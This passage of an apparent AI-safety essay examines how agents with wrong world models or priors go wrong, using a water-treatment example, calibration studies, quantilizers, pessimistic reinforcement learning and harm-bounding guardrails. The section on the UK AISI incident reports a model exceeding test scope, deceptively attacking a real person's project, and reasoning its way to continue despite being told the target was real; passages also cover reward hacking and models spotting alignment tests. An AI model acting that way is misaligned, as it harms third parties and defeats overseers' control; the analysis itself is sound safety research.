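The water agency's safe and risky models put the chance of poison at 0.1 and 20 percent. If both are false and the agent learns from many similar towns, it settles on the risky model if the treatment has poisoned more than about 4.0 percent of them, and on the safe model otherwise. Under u1, the treatment is worse than the status quo when the true chance exceeds 3.6 percent. The agent therefore chooses wrongly only when the true chance is between 3.6 and 4.0 percent, and loses at most 0.4 points. An agent with only the safe model would use the treatment whatever happened in the other towns, and would lose 18 points if the true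 chance were 20 percent.

Two false models do almost as well as the true one here because the agent only has to know whether the danger is above or below a threshold. The result is also partly luck. Under u2 the threshold is 1.9 percent, so the agent can lose up to 2.3 points, though the problem is still much smaller than it was.

The gain disappears when all the models share a mistake. Suppose the other towns have plastic pipes, the agency's town has lead pipes, and neither model includes pipes. The agent concludes from hundreds of safe results elsewhere that the treatment is safe. If the true chance of poison in its own town is 20 percent, it loses 18 points, as it did with one model. Adding a thousand more models that omit pipes would not change this.

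Most cases probably fall somewhere between these two. Suppose that each of K models has a shared error with variance c² and an independent error with variance d². The error of their average then has variance:

c² + d²/K

If c is 1 and d is 2, this is 5 with one model, 1.4 with ten and 1.004 with a thousand. After the first ten models, the designers would do better to look for one that does not share the common error.

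Stronger search can reduce or eliminate the gain. The effect depends largely on the tail of the errors, meaning how often very large errors occur. With normally distributed errors, more search widens the gap between what the agent expects and what it gets, but still improves the result. The agent that mistakes noise of 3 for noise of 1 gets 0.8 from 100 options and 1.2 from 10,000, while the gap grows from 3.2 to 4.9.

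Larger errors can be more common than this. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimization stays useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail gets heavier, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. These results come from particular families of distributions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. It finds that this dependence does not change the kind of Goodhart effect when both tails are light, but gives an example of over-optimization with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error.

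Search can cancel the benefit of a better prior. Suppose an agent correctly predicts the values of most plans, and these values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A few plans are traps, which the agent values at 100 but which are actually worth −100. The agent compares a random sample of plans and takes the one with the highest predicted value. A better prior makes traps 100 times rarer.

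| Plans compared | Average true value if 1 plan in 10,000 is a trap | Average true value if 1 plan in 1,000,000 is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | −61.8 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | −100.0 | −61.4 |

When the agent searches 10,000 plans, the better prior turns a disaster into a good result. But if it searches 100 times as many, the result is almost as bad as the original disaster. The benefit lasts only if designers limit the search, or if traps become rarer faster than the search grows.

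The table also understates the risk, because it assumes the agent samples plans at random. A planner that keeps improving its best plan, as the planners in the Wall experiment did, can reach traps much sooner. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a prior can reliably account for the flaws in plans that a search has optimized to score well under that same prior.

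## Would a more capable agent correct its own world model?

Ordinary progress in AI will remove the world-model errors that events expose quickly and with little harm, but other errors can persist in a very capable agent. The failures described so far might be temporary, because an agent that understood the world better would not misjudge how far its own actions move it, or overlook what a treatment does to lead pipes. A flaw in an agent's values, by contrast, could survive any increase in ability.

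### Why events correct beliefs but not values

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the argument in item 21 of *AGI Ruin*: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." If a network predicts that water is clean and a test finds poison, training can use the error to improve the network's predictions. There is also roughly one right answer to how the world works, so training pushes agents with very different goals towards the same beliefs. Utility functions have no such right answer. An agent can consistently pursue a goal that nobody wants without any observation contradicting that goal.

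Better reasoning also corrects many beliefs at once. Fixing a flaw that leads an agent to misread evidence in chemistry will probably reduce its mistakes in economics too, whereas making the agent care more about people would not improve its chemistry.

A competent agent has its own reasons to look for errors in its beliefs. The water agency's agent loses 18 points by using a treatment that it wrongly thinks is safe, and an agent that only wanted staples would need accurate predictions just as much. But an agent with the wrong values has no similar reason to change them, because the change would make things worse by its present values.

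A more capable agent would also be better at acting on its doubts. It could design better experiments and notice that several small surprises have the same cause. Most importantly, it could think of hypotheses that its designers left out, such as the effect of old pipes. More data alone would not supply these hypotheses. If all the hypotheses an agent considers are false, more data can make it confident in the least bad one.

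### Can training correct values too?

Critics reply that a loss function, rather than reality, adjusts a neural network, and that developers choose what the loss function measures. If half the training examples penalize bad conduct, training corrects bad conduct as directly as it corrects bad predictions. The feedback can also become more detailed as the system improves, so a system that has learned not to lie can then learn the exceptions to that rule.

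Defenders of the asymmetry answer that training scores depend only on what a system does, so an agent with a different goal would score just as well if it expected good behaviour to serve that goal. Learning half of what people value also creates no pressure to learn the rest. The essay on MIRI's site adds that human raters make systematic errors, and that nobody can safely train a system by letting it do lethal things and penalizing the results.

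A narrower form of the asymmetry still holds after this exchange. After training, events continue to contradict false predictions, but somebody has to judge whether an outcome was good. However, item 21 also warns about values that look right in the tested cases but are wrong in a wider range of cases, and beliefs can fail in the same way. A network that predicts perfectly in towns with plastic pipes gets no correction about lead pipes. Training can correct an error about facts or values only if the error affects the feedback.

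### Which errors does greater capability remove?

| What the error concerns | Example at the water agency | Does greater capability remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Events with frequent feedback | How the treatment changes acidity, which the agent measures hourly | Yes, if the agent keeps learning |
| Situations the agent has never entered | How the treatment reacts with lead pipes | Only where principles it already knows still apply |
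| Quantities the agent cannot observe | A contaminant that no sensor detects | Only if the quantity leaves some trace |
| Harm that nobody can undo | A poisoning discovered when people fall ill | Only if the agent foresees the harm |

Frequent feedback gives the agent many chances to find a mistake, and a more capable agent needs fewer of them. In the Wall experiment, for example, an agent that compared its moves with their results would soon have noticed the error about action sizes. But the agent has to keep learning. If developers stop updating a network after training, it can use new evidence only while that evidence is in its input.

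In new situations, faster thinking cannot replace missing data. If the treatment poisoned 3.6 percent of supplies, the level above which the agent should refuse it under u1, 82 tests in a row would still all come out safe about one time in twenty. An agent with no other relevant knowledge would therefore need about 82 safe tests, in conditions like those of its own town, to be reasonably confident that the risk was below 3.6 percent. Knowledge can reduce this number. An agent that understands how acidic water dissolves lead may foresee the danger without any tests, but only if the chemistry it knows covers everything important in the new town.

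A quantity that the agent can't observe directly may still have observable effects. Hospital records could reveal a contaminant that the water sensors miss, and a more capable agent is more likely to check them. But if nothing the agent can observe depends on the contaminant, reasoning won't reveal it, as with the stuck sensor. A false belief about people's values can go uncorrected in the same way, since the agent observes only what people say and do.

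When harm is irreversible, the agent does get feedback, but too late. Suppose the agent gives the risky model 1 percent probability, that model is true, and the agent treats one town after another. On average, the first poisoning happens in the fifth town. Under u1, there is a 91 percent chance that it happens early enough to make the agent stop at once. The agent then corrects its false belief, but only after poisoning a town. For larger disasters, the MIRI essay warns that "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". Greater capability helps only if the agent predicts the harm or tests its plan on a small scale first.

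A more capable agent can also make new errors because strong optimizers tend to choose unfamiliar plans, as Demski pointed out. If a planner compares 10 tested plans with 990 untested ones, and the predicted values have the same distribution in both groups, an untested plan will rank first 99 percent of the time. The agent's model may have improved everywhere, but the agent now relies on it mostly in areas where the model has been corrected least.

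### How well do frontier models know their limits?

An agent that knew which of its predictions were unreliable could avoid depending on them. Researchers have tested a small part of this ability by asking language models how likely they are to succeed at a task.

Capability seems to improve calibration on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the larger model in each generation was better calibrated. The Brier score measures forecast error, with 0 being perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, compared with 0.367 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite also did worse than models from the previous generation, so newer models were not always better.

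Results on longer work are less encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts, one after another, that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. Even after seeing their own failures, all the models predicted success more than half the time. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to accept fewer contracts and earned more. The models chose roughly as an expected-utility maximizer would given their estimates, so their poor results came mainly from bad predictions.

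Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to estimate their chances of success after every step of a software task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the task went on. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge the finished work on 100 harder software tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied less familiar problems in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated.

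| Study | Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

The model solved nine open conjectures, which is impressive, but its own estimates implied that it would solve about 54. It chose problems it rated highly, so the list probably contained many that it overrated (the optimizer's curse). A calibrated forecaster could choose problems the same way and still be right on average, so the selection doesn't excuse the forecast.

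The model ranked its chances of solving the conjectures moderately well but greatly overestimated them. In about 71 percent of pairs of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, it had given the solved one the higher probability. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75 percent chance, and 5 of the other 70.

Developers can correct the overestimate when they have results from similar tasks. In the coding study, rescaling GPT's estimates reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to 1. But rescaling does not help the model tell which tasks it will fail. Asking GPT to look for bugs didn't help much with this either, although there were signs that it helped Gemini and Claude.

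Agreement between models is not much reassurance either. Kaddour and colleagues asked the three models to predict, before the work began, whether an attempt would succeed. All three made the same prediction in 87 percent of cases, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. An agent that was wrong and consulted the other two models would usually have found that they made the same mistake.

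Models may also learn that they are failing only when the work is nearly over, too late to prevent irreversible harm. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed five open-weight models through research tasks of up to 80 tool calls. At the end, a successful run had a higher stated confidence than a failed one 85 percent of the time. Halfway through, the figure was at most 60 percent, where chance would give 50. The researchers suggest that agents often change their line of search, so their early confidence concerns an approach they later drop.

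An agent can also estimate each step's chance of success correctly and still misjudge the whole plan. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two steps each succeed half the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25 percent chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 50 percent if the steps always succeed together and 0 if one succeeds only when the other fails. For a plan of ten steps that each have a 90 percent chance of success, multiplying gives 35 percent, but the true chance could be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent, depending on how the steps are related.

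Some overconfidence may reflect what models report rather than what they represent internally. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tried to predict success from agents' internal activity. In all nine combinations of model and environment, a method using this activity predicted success better than methods using output probabilities. Developers could use such signals to stop an agent that is likely to fail, if they have known outcomes to train the method on.

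These studies concern a model's beliefs about whether it will complete a task, which are easier to check than most of its beliefs about the world. They show that greater capability has not yet made these beliefs reliable, although newer models may do better.

### When correct information does not change what an agent does

In July 2026, an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, seemed at first to be a case of a false belief about consequences. The institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it used deception to attack a real person's software project. UK AISI's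 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. In its first account of the incident, UK AISI was unsure how far the model believed it was in a fictional test. If that belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. The researchers edited the notes from which the model resumed its work, adding up to 16 statements that the target was a real, unrelated person and that the attack was outside the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but the attack rate did not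 fall. With all 16, the model continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

This is strong evidence that the model was not simply mistaken about who the target was. One of the added notes explained that the attack would not help the model complete its task, which a competent agent should have wanted to know whatever its values were. The same test separates an agent that trusts a broken sensor from one that values the reading itself.

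The model's reasoning also tended to favour continuing the attack. In one case, it took signs that the target used AI coding tools as evidence that the target was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the target was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that it was simulated. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the target was simulated, although another model judged that the new evidence suggested it was real in 18 of 25 runs. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of general ability does not explain them.

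The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, whether or not they were true. If so, feedback was strengthening false beliefs instead of correcting them. Their evidence is indirect because they did not have access to the training details.

The experiment does not show that the model wanted to hurt anyone, and it does not rule out that false beliefs contributed to the original incident. The model's answers to direct questions may differ from the beliefs that guided its actions, so it may have ignored what it knew or convinced itself otherwise. The edited notes also still listed the attack among its next steps. The target in the replay was in fact simulated, although the model mentioned that tool results might be simulated in only 9 percent of runs.

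By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which the false belief had an obvious source outside the model. The testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Another test, with 100 simulated scenarios, gives mixed evidence about capability. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an unauthorized attack in 60 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The rate also rose across three OpenAI models, from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. But GPT-6 Astra usually said that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate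 may not reflect what it would do in a real system.

Anthropic's later models reached the final stage in 1 percent of runs or fewer. They also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had better values or were better at recognizing tests.

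## Which decision rules protect an agent whose prior is wrong, and at what cost?

Designers who can't make an agent's probabilities reliable can change how it uses them. Several decision rules keep the water agency's agent from using the treatment even when it thinks poisoning is very unlikely. But each rule works only if something other than the prior is right, and each makes the agent reject some good options along with the bad ones.

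### Judging an action by its worst plausible model

The simplest rule ignores the probabilities of the world models. It takes a set S of plausible models and judges each action by the model in which that action does worst:

choose the action a that maximizes min_(m in S) Σ_o P(o | a, m) · u(o)

Suppose S contains the safe and risky models and u1 is correct. The treatment scores −12 in its worst model and the status quo scores 6 in both, so the agent keeps the status quo, even if it gives the risky model only a one-in-a-million chance of being true. An agent that averages over the two models would keep the status quo only if it gave the risky one a probability of at least about 18 percent.

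The rule can work even if the true model is not in S. If the true chance of poison is 13 percent, both models are false, but the risky one is still pessimistic enough to give the right answer. The rule fails if every model in S is too optimistic. If they all leave out lead pipes and put the chance of poison at 1 percent or less, the treatment scores at least 8.9 and the agent uses it.

A worst-case agent isn't always passive. If a perfect test lowers the score by one point, the plan "test, then treat only if the result is safe" scores 9.0 in the safe model and 8.2 in the risky one. Its worst score beats the status quo, so the agent runs the test. But if S also includes a model in which the treatment is risky and the test always comes back "safe", the plan's worst score falls to −13 and the agent keeps the status quo.

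Adding more models to S can also make the agent reckless. Suppose we add a far-fetched model in which untreated water carries a germ that poisons the supply a quarter of the time, and the treatment kills the germ. The status quo now has a worst score of −20.5, so the agent prefers the treatment, whose worst score is −12. S has to include the real danger but still leave at least one acceptable action.

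The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a gentler version for decision makers who distrust their own models. The agent has a reference model m₀ and may consider any other model, but pays less attention to models that are further from m₀:

choose the action a that maximizes min_m [ Σ_o P(o | a, m) · u(o) + θ · KL(m, m₀) ]

The KL divergence here compares the two models' predictions for the action, and a smaller θ makes the agent more cautious. With the safe model as the reference, the treatment scores 5.64 at θ = 20, so the agent narrowly keeps the status quo. At θ = 30, the treatment scores 8.88 and the agent uses it.

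This rule still depends on the reference model's probabilities. If the probability of poison in that model were one in 100,000, the treatment would score 9.95 even with θ = 20. If it were zero, any model with a positive probability of poison would have infinite divergence, and no value of θ above zero would help.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how hard the agent optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea, which Jessica Taylor presented at a workshop in 2016. The designers choose a base distribution γ over actions, such as how often a person might take each action. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random, in proportion to γ, from the top fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1).

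No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. So if c(a) is the harm done by action a, and is never negative:

average harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average harm under γ

The bound holds however wrong the agent's world model and utility function are, because even the worst ranking can only restrict the choice to the most harmful tenth of γ. Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves higher expected utility.

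Suppose the agency's human managers would use the treatment 1 percent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks the treatment first and fills the rest of its top tenth with the status quo, so it uses the treatment 10 percent of the time. If the risky model is true, the chance of poisoning the supply rises from 0.2 percent under the managers to 2 percent under the quantilizer, which reaches the tenfold limit. The quantilizer's average score is then 4.2, compared with −12 for a maximizer.

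The protection comes entirely from the managers' caution. If they would use the treatment at least 10 percent of the time, the quantilizer always uses it.

The bound also weakens when harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, and a person makes each of them 1 percent of the time, so the chance of disaster is one in a million. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses separately at each step, it could make each choice 10 percent of the time, which raises the chance to one in a thousand. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

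It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer with current methods. A comment on a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought describes training one as an open problem.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, changes what counts as a hypothesis. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such models, and it can describe one part of the world while leaving the rest open. In simplified form, the agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis h and averages across hypotheses:

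choose the action a that maximizes Σ_h P(h) · min_(m in h) Σ_o P(o | a, m) · u(o)

This rule reduces to the joint-prior rule with a known utility function when every hypothesis contains a single model, and to worst-case choice when there is only one hypothesis.

The theory assumes that the truth belongs to one of the sets, which is a weaker assumption than realizability. The coin agent that considered only 0.3 and 0.8 became almost certain of a false hypothesis. The hypothesis "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8" is true of a fair coin, and would remain true if the chance of heads varied within that range from toss to toss. Such hypotheses suit an agent that is too small to model the whole world but can learn some reliable regularities.

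At the water agency, one hypothesis might be that the treatment poisons at most 0.1 percent of supplies, and another only that old pipes could raise the figure to anything up to 20 percent. Under u1 their worst cases are 9.89 and −12, so the agent keeps the status quo if the second hypothesis has a probability above 18 percent. The threshold is the same as with the risky model, but the second hypothesis is also true if the figure is 7 percent or varies with the age of the pipes. If the second hypothesis allowed any figure up to 100 percent, the threshold would fall to 3.5 percent.

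Vague hypotheses make the agent pass up good bets. Suppose a bet on the fair coin wins 1.5 on tails and loses 1 on heads, for an average gain of 0.25. If the agent's only hypothesis is that the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.8, its worst-case expected loss is 0.5, so it refuses. It could accept if it also had the hypothesis "between 0.45 and 0.55" and had seen enough tosses to favour it. If none of the agent's hypotheses contains the truth, the theory's guarantees don't apply.

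### Pessimism in learned world models

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning turned pessimism into practical methods. In 2020, two groups did this separately for learned world models.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward r for each action a in state s:

penalized reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

In this formula, u is an estimate of the model's error. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized score in the model is never higher than its true score. MOPO's learned policy is then guaranteed to do almost as well as any policy that stays where u is small, which usually includes the policy that collected the data.

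Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, instead draw a sharp boundary between known and unknown combinations of state and action. Their method labels a combination "known" only if it can guarantee that the model is accurate there. In the agent's model, every other combination leads to a final state with a large penalty. MOReL had the best results on 12 of 20 benchmark settings.

For the water agency, λ should be 110 under u1, because the best and worst outcomes are 110 points apart. The model's true error about poison is 19.9 percentage points. If u equals this error, the treatment scores 9.89 − 21.89 = −12, its true value. If u is one percentage point, the treatment scores 8.79 and the agent uses it. MOReL would reject the treatment if it detected that it had no data on lead pipes.

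Neither method can measure the true error in practice. Yu and colleagues estimated it with the largest standard deviation predicted by any model in an ensemble, and wrote that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees". It still worked well on some hard tasks. In one, the policy had to make a simulated cheetah run and jump, using data from a cheetah that had learned to run. In another, it had to make a simulated ant run at an angle, using data from the ant running straight ahead.

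| Task | Best run in the data | Same method without the penalty | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah jumping | 1,809 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Ant running at an angle | 2,312 | 14 | 2,531 |

The ant result suggests that the penalty can prevent severe model exploitation. But on data from a hopping robot that included expert runs, MOPO scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for copying the behaviour in the data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match an expert whose behaviour is in its data.

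Later methods improved on these. On the 12 walking and running tasks described earlier, Ni and colleagues list an average score of 70.3 for MOPO, about 13 points below the best recent cautious method. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes using penalties of this kind to train policies for real robots.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that, in theory, a pessimistic agent can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly. The drawback, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the agent avoids poorly covered options even when they are excellent.

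A pessimistic penalty can greatly reduce an agent's performance. When Ni and colleagues added their strongest penalty to NEUBAY, its average score on nine further robot tasks fell from 64.7 to 42.5. On four maze tasks, even their mildest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that avoids choosing one penalty in advance. It trains policies ranging from optimistic to pessimistic, then selects among them according to the situation once the agent starts acting in the real environment.

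Caution in one stage of training may not carry over to the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on human preferences with three strengths of penalty for straying from the original model. They then trained each version further against a learned reward and compared the reward with the model's accuracy on maths problems. Their measure of reward hacking was 31.1 with the weakest penalty, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest. This is weak evidence, because three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and it concerns errors in a reward model, not a world model.

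### When measured uncertainty misses the error

All the methods that penalize uncertainty share a premise that Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, writes out as an explicit assumption. The average error in the reward is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty that the agent measures. The paper's rule divides an action's estimated value μ by a number that grows with disagreement:

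score = μ / (1 + λ(α·σ_m + β·σ_h))

Here σ_m is the disagreement among several learned value estimates, σ_h is the disagreement among the people who rate the action, and λ, α and β set the strength of the discount.

In a 10-by-10 grid with three trap squares that gave a high reward but were harmful, the rule cut visits to the traps by 93.6 percent, from about 4,290 to 274. But the experiment built in the link between disagreement and traps, because the "people" were three programs, one of which gave much noisier ratings on trap squares than elsewhere. In a smaller grid, agents visited the trap about 16 times without the discount, four times when the discount used only the learned estimates, and almost never when it also used the ratings. Singha acknowledges that learned estimates can reach "spurious agreement" on a false reward.

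The formula also has a weakness when μ is negative. Dividing μ by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. The paper's guarantees about the score apply only when μ is not negative.

Much depends on the premise, as two cases with ten learned models at the water agency show. In the first case, nine models match the safe model and one matches the risky model, while in the second, all ten match the safe model. The status quo scores 6 in both cases.

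| Rule | Treatment's score with one risky model | Treatment's score with none |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the models | 7.70 | 9.89 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 0.78 | 9.89 |
| Singha's discount (λ = 2, α = 0.5, no human ratings) | 0.97 | 9.89 |
| Worst model | −12.00 | 9.89 |

If just one model disagrees with the rest, all three cautious rules reject the treatment, while the plain average accepts it. When all the models share a mistake, every rule gives the same wrong answer. Pessimism therefore helps only against errors that make the models disagree.

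### A bound on the probability of harm

A guardrail can apply caution without changing the agent's decision rule. The agent proposes an action, and a separate system blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive a bound that such a system could use.

The system has a prior over theories of the world and updates it with Bayes' rule. It ranks the theories by their current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Then it judges the action by the theory it has kept that predicts the most harm. If P(true) is the prior probability of the true theory and α is less than δ · P(true), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every point in time:

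true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

The proof relies on the fact that, under Bayesian updating, misleading evidence has at most a δ chance of ever pushing the true theory's probability below δ times its starting value. If the probability doesn't fall that far, it stays above α, so the system keeps the true theory. The kept theory that predicts the most harm then predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

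Suppose the risky model is true and starts with a probability of 1 percent, and the designers want 95 percent confidence. Then δ is 0.05 and α must be just under 0.0005. The system keeps the risky model and sets the bound at 20 percent, so it blocks the treatment if the limit is, for example, 1 percent. It would drop the risky model only after about 14 safe results in a row from other towns. The chance of such a run is 4.4 percent, which is within the 5 percent allowed.

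The bound holds only if the true theory has a prior above zero, so it still assumes realizability. Designers also have to set α without knowing the true theory's prior. If they set it very low to be safe, the system keeps many far-fetched theories. One theory in which the treatment is poisonous and another in which untreated water is poisonous would together block every option.

Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulation. An agent chose among ten slot machines, and a payout above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the predicted risk. The agent's prior included the true theory, so the simulation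 did not test what happens when every theory in the prior is false.

The paper also considers a faulty sensor for harm. The system might have one theory in which the sensor records harm correctly and another in which harm is whatever the sensor records. The two make the same predictions until the sensor first fails, and after that the evidence favours the wrong one. But if α is small enough, the system very probably still has both theories before the first failure. If tampering with the sensor is harmful under the correct theory, the system can block the first attempt. This does not help if the sensor was stuck from the start.

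Bengio and colleagues list several problems to solve before such a bound could work as a safeguard. Computing the probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and the agent might learn to propose actions that exploit the network's errors. They also hope to derive bounds from partial theories, which could remove the need for one theory that is right about everything. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on this kind of cautious, predictive AI.

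### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes stronger assurances, modelled on those for aircraft and nuclear plants. A guaranteed safe system has a world model that describes the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

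The proof holds only relative to the world model. At the water agency, a verifier using the safe model could correctly prove that the treatment poisons the supply at most 1 percent of the time, and the water would still be poisoned. If the model instead allowed for any effect of old pipes up to 20 percent, the proof would fail and the agency would keep the status quo.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask that the model cover every effect relevant to safety and exaggerate the danger where possible. They rank world models by how much safety each kind could provide. A black-box simulator learned from data ranks low. Models that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. They would represent people by a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to hold for all of them, citing Kosoy's work among others. They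 also point out that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells.

They have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. One is that the guarantee can include doubt about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least:

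(1 − ε)^n

For 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.1 percent, that is only 37 percent. Raising it to 99 percent requires an ε of about 0.001 percent, which someone has to justify.

Another reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must have an accurate world model, so such models are possible. This is plausible for an AI that seizes control on purpose, but it doesn't cover accidents caused by an agent like the water agent, which is dangerous because its model is bad.

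The last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. I find this the most convincing reply, because an engineer who reads the model might notice that it leaves out the pipes, though explicit assumptions can still be false. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, has funded research on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

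### Can caution be written into the prior?

Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* argues that special rules for caution are unnecessary. Anyone who prefers a worst-case rule must have a reason to think that averaging would go wrong. That reason is information the designers can include in the average. They can then ask how bad the problem would be and how much it is worth giving up to avoid it.

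The mathematics partly supports him. Under Hansen and Sargent's rule, the agent chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would if it believed the reference model and had the utility function −e^(−u/θ), which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Picking the action with the best worst case across the safe and risky models also gives the same answer as averaging over the two models with at least 18 percent of the weight on the risky one.

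An average can also express trade-offs, which a minimum cannot. Suppose a new treatment is worth a million points in the safe model and 5.9 in the risky one. A worst-case agent keeps the status quo at 6, giving up about a million points in the safe model to avoid losing 0.1 in the risky one. It would make the same choice however large the gain in the safe model. In Armstrong's example, one variable out of a trillion trillion is essential and nobody knows which, so a worst-case agent treats every one of them as essential.

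Armstrong says his argument is not fully proven, and accepts that a minimum might be safer in practice if people are bad at correcting for their own biases. He also says that Goodhart problems will always remain if the designers leave out a key variable. The lead pipes are such a variable. His argument is strongest when designers know what they are unsure about, and applies less to errors that nobody has thought of. A designer might know only that similar models have often missed something, which is a reason to be cautious but is hard to turn into a probability for each action.

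A reader's comment under the post gives a case where the worst-case rule seems right. A vehicle has to cross ground where an opponent has hidden landmines, and nobody can predict where. Suppose there are three roads and one mine. An agent that considers each road equally likely to be mined has no reason to prefer one, and may always take the left one. An opponent who learns this puts the mine there and hits the vehicle every time. If the agent plans for the worst placement, it picks a road at random, and the opponent has at most a one-in-three chance of hitting the vehicle.

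Because of the optimizer's curse, an agent that searches through many plans tends to pick ones it has overrated. For a water agency, the effect is much as if an opponent had hidden poison where the agency would look, even though there is no opponent. A Bayesian agent could correct for this too if it knew how large and how common the errors were.

Armstrong's objection matters most for what an agent loses by not acting. In the earlier case of 100 towns, the treatment is safe in 90 and risky in ten. A worst-case agent that can't run a test keeps the status quo everywhere and gives up 1.7 points per town on average. If the designers were wrong and the treatment is risky in all 100, the same caution avoids a loss of 18 points per town. The rule does better on average if the chance that they are wrong in this way is more than about 9 percent. The designers have to estimate that chance whichever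 rule they choose.
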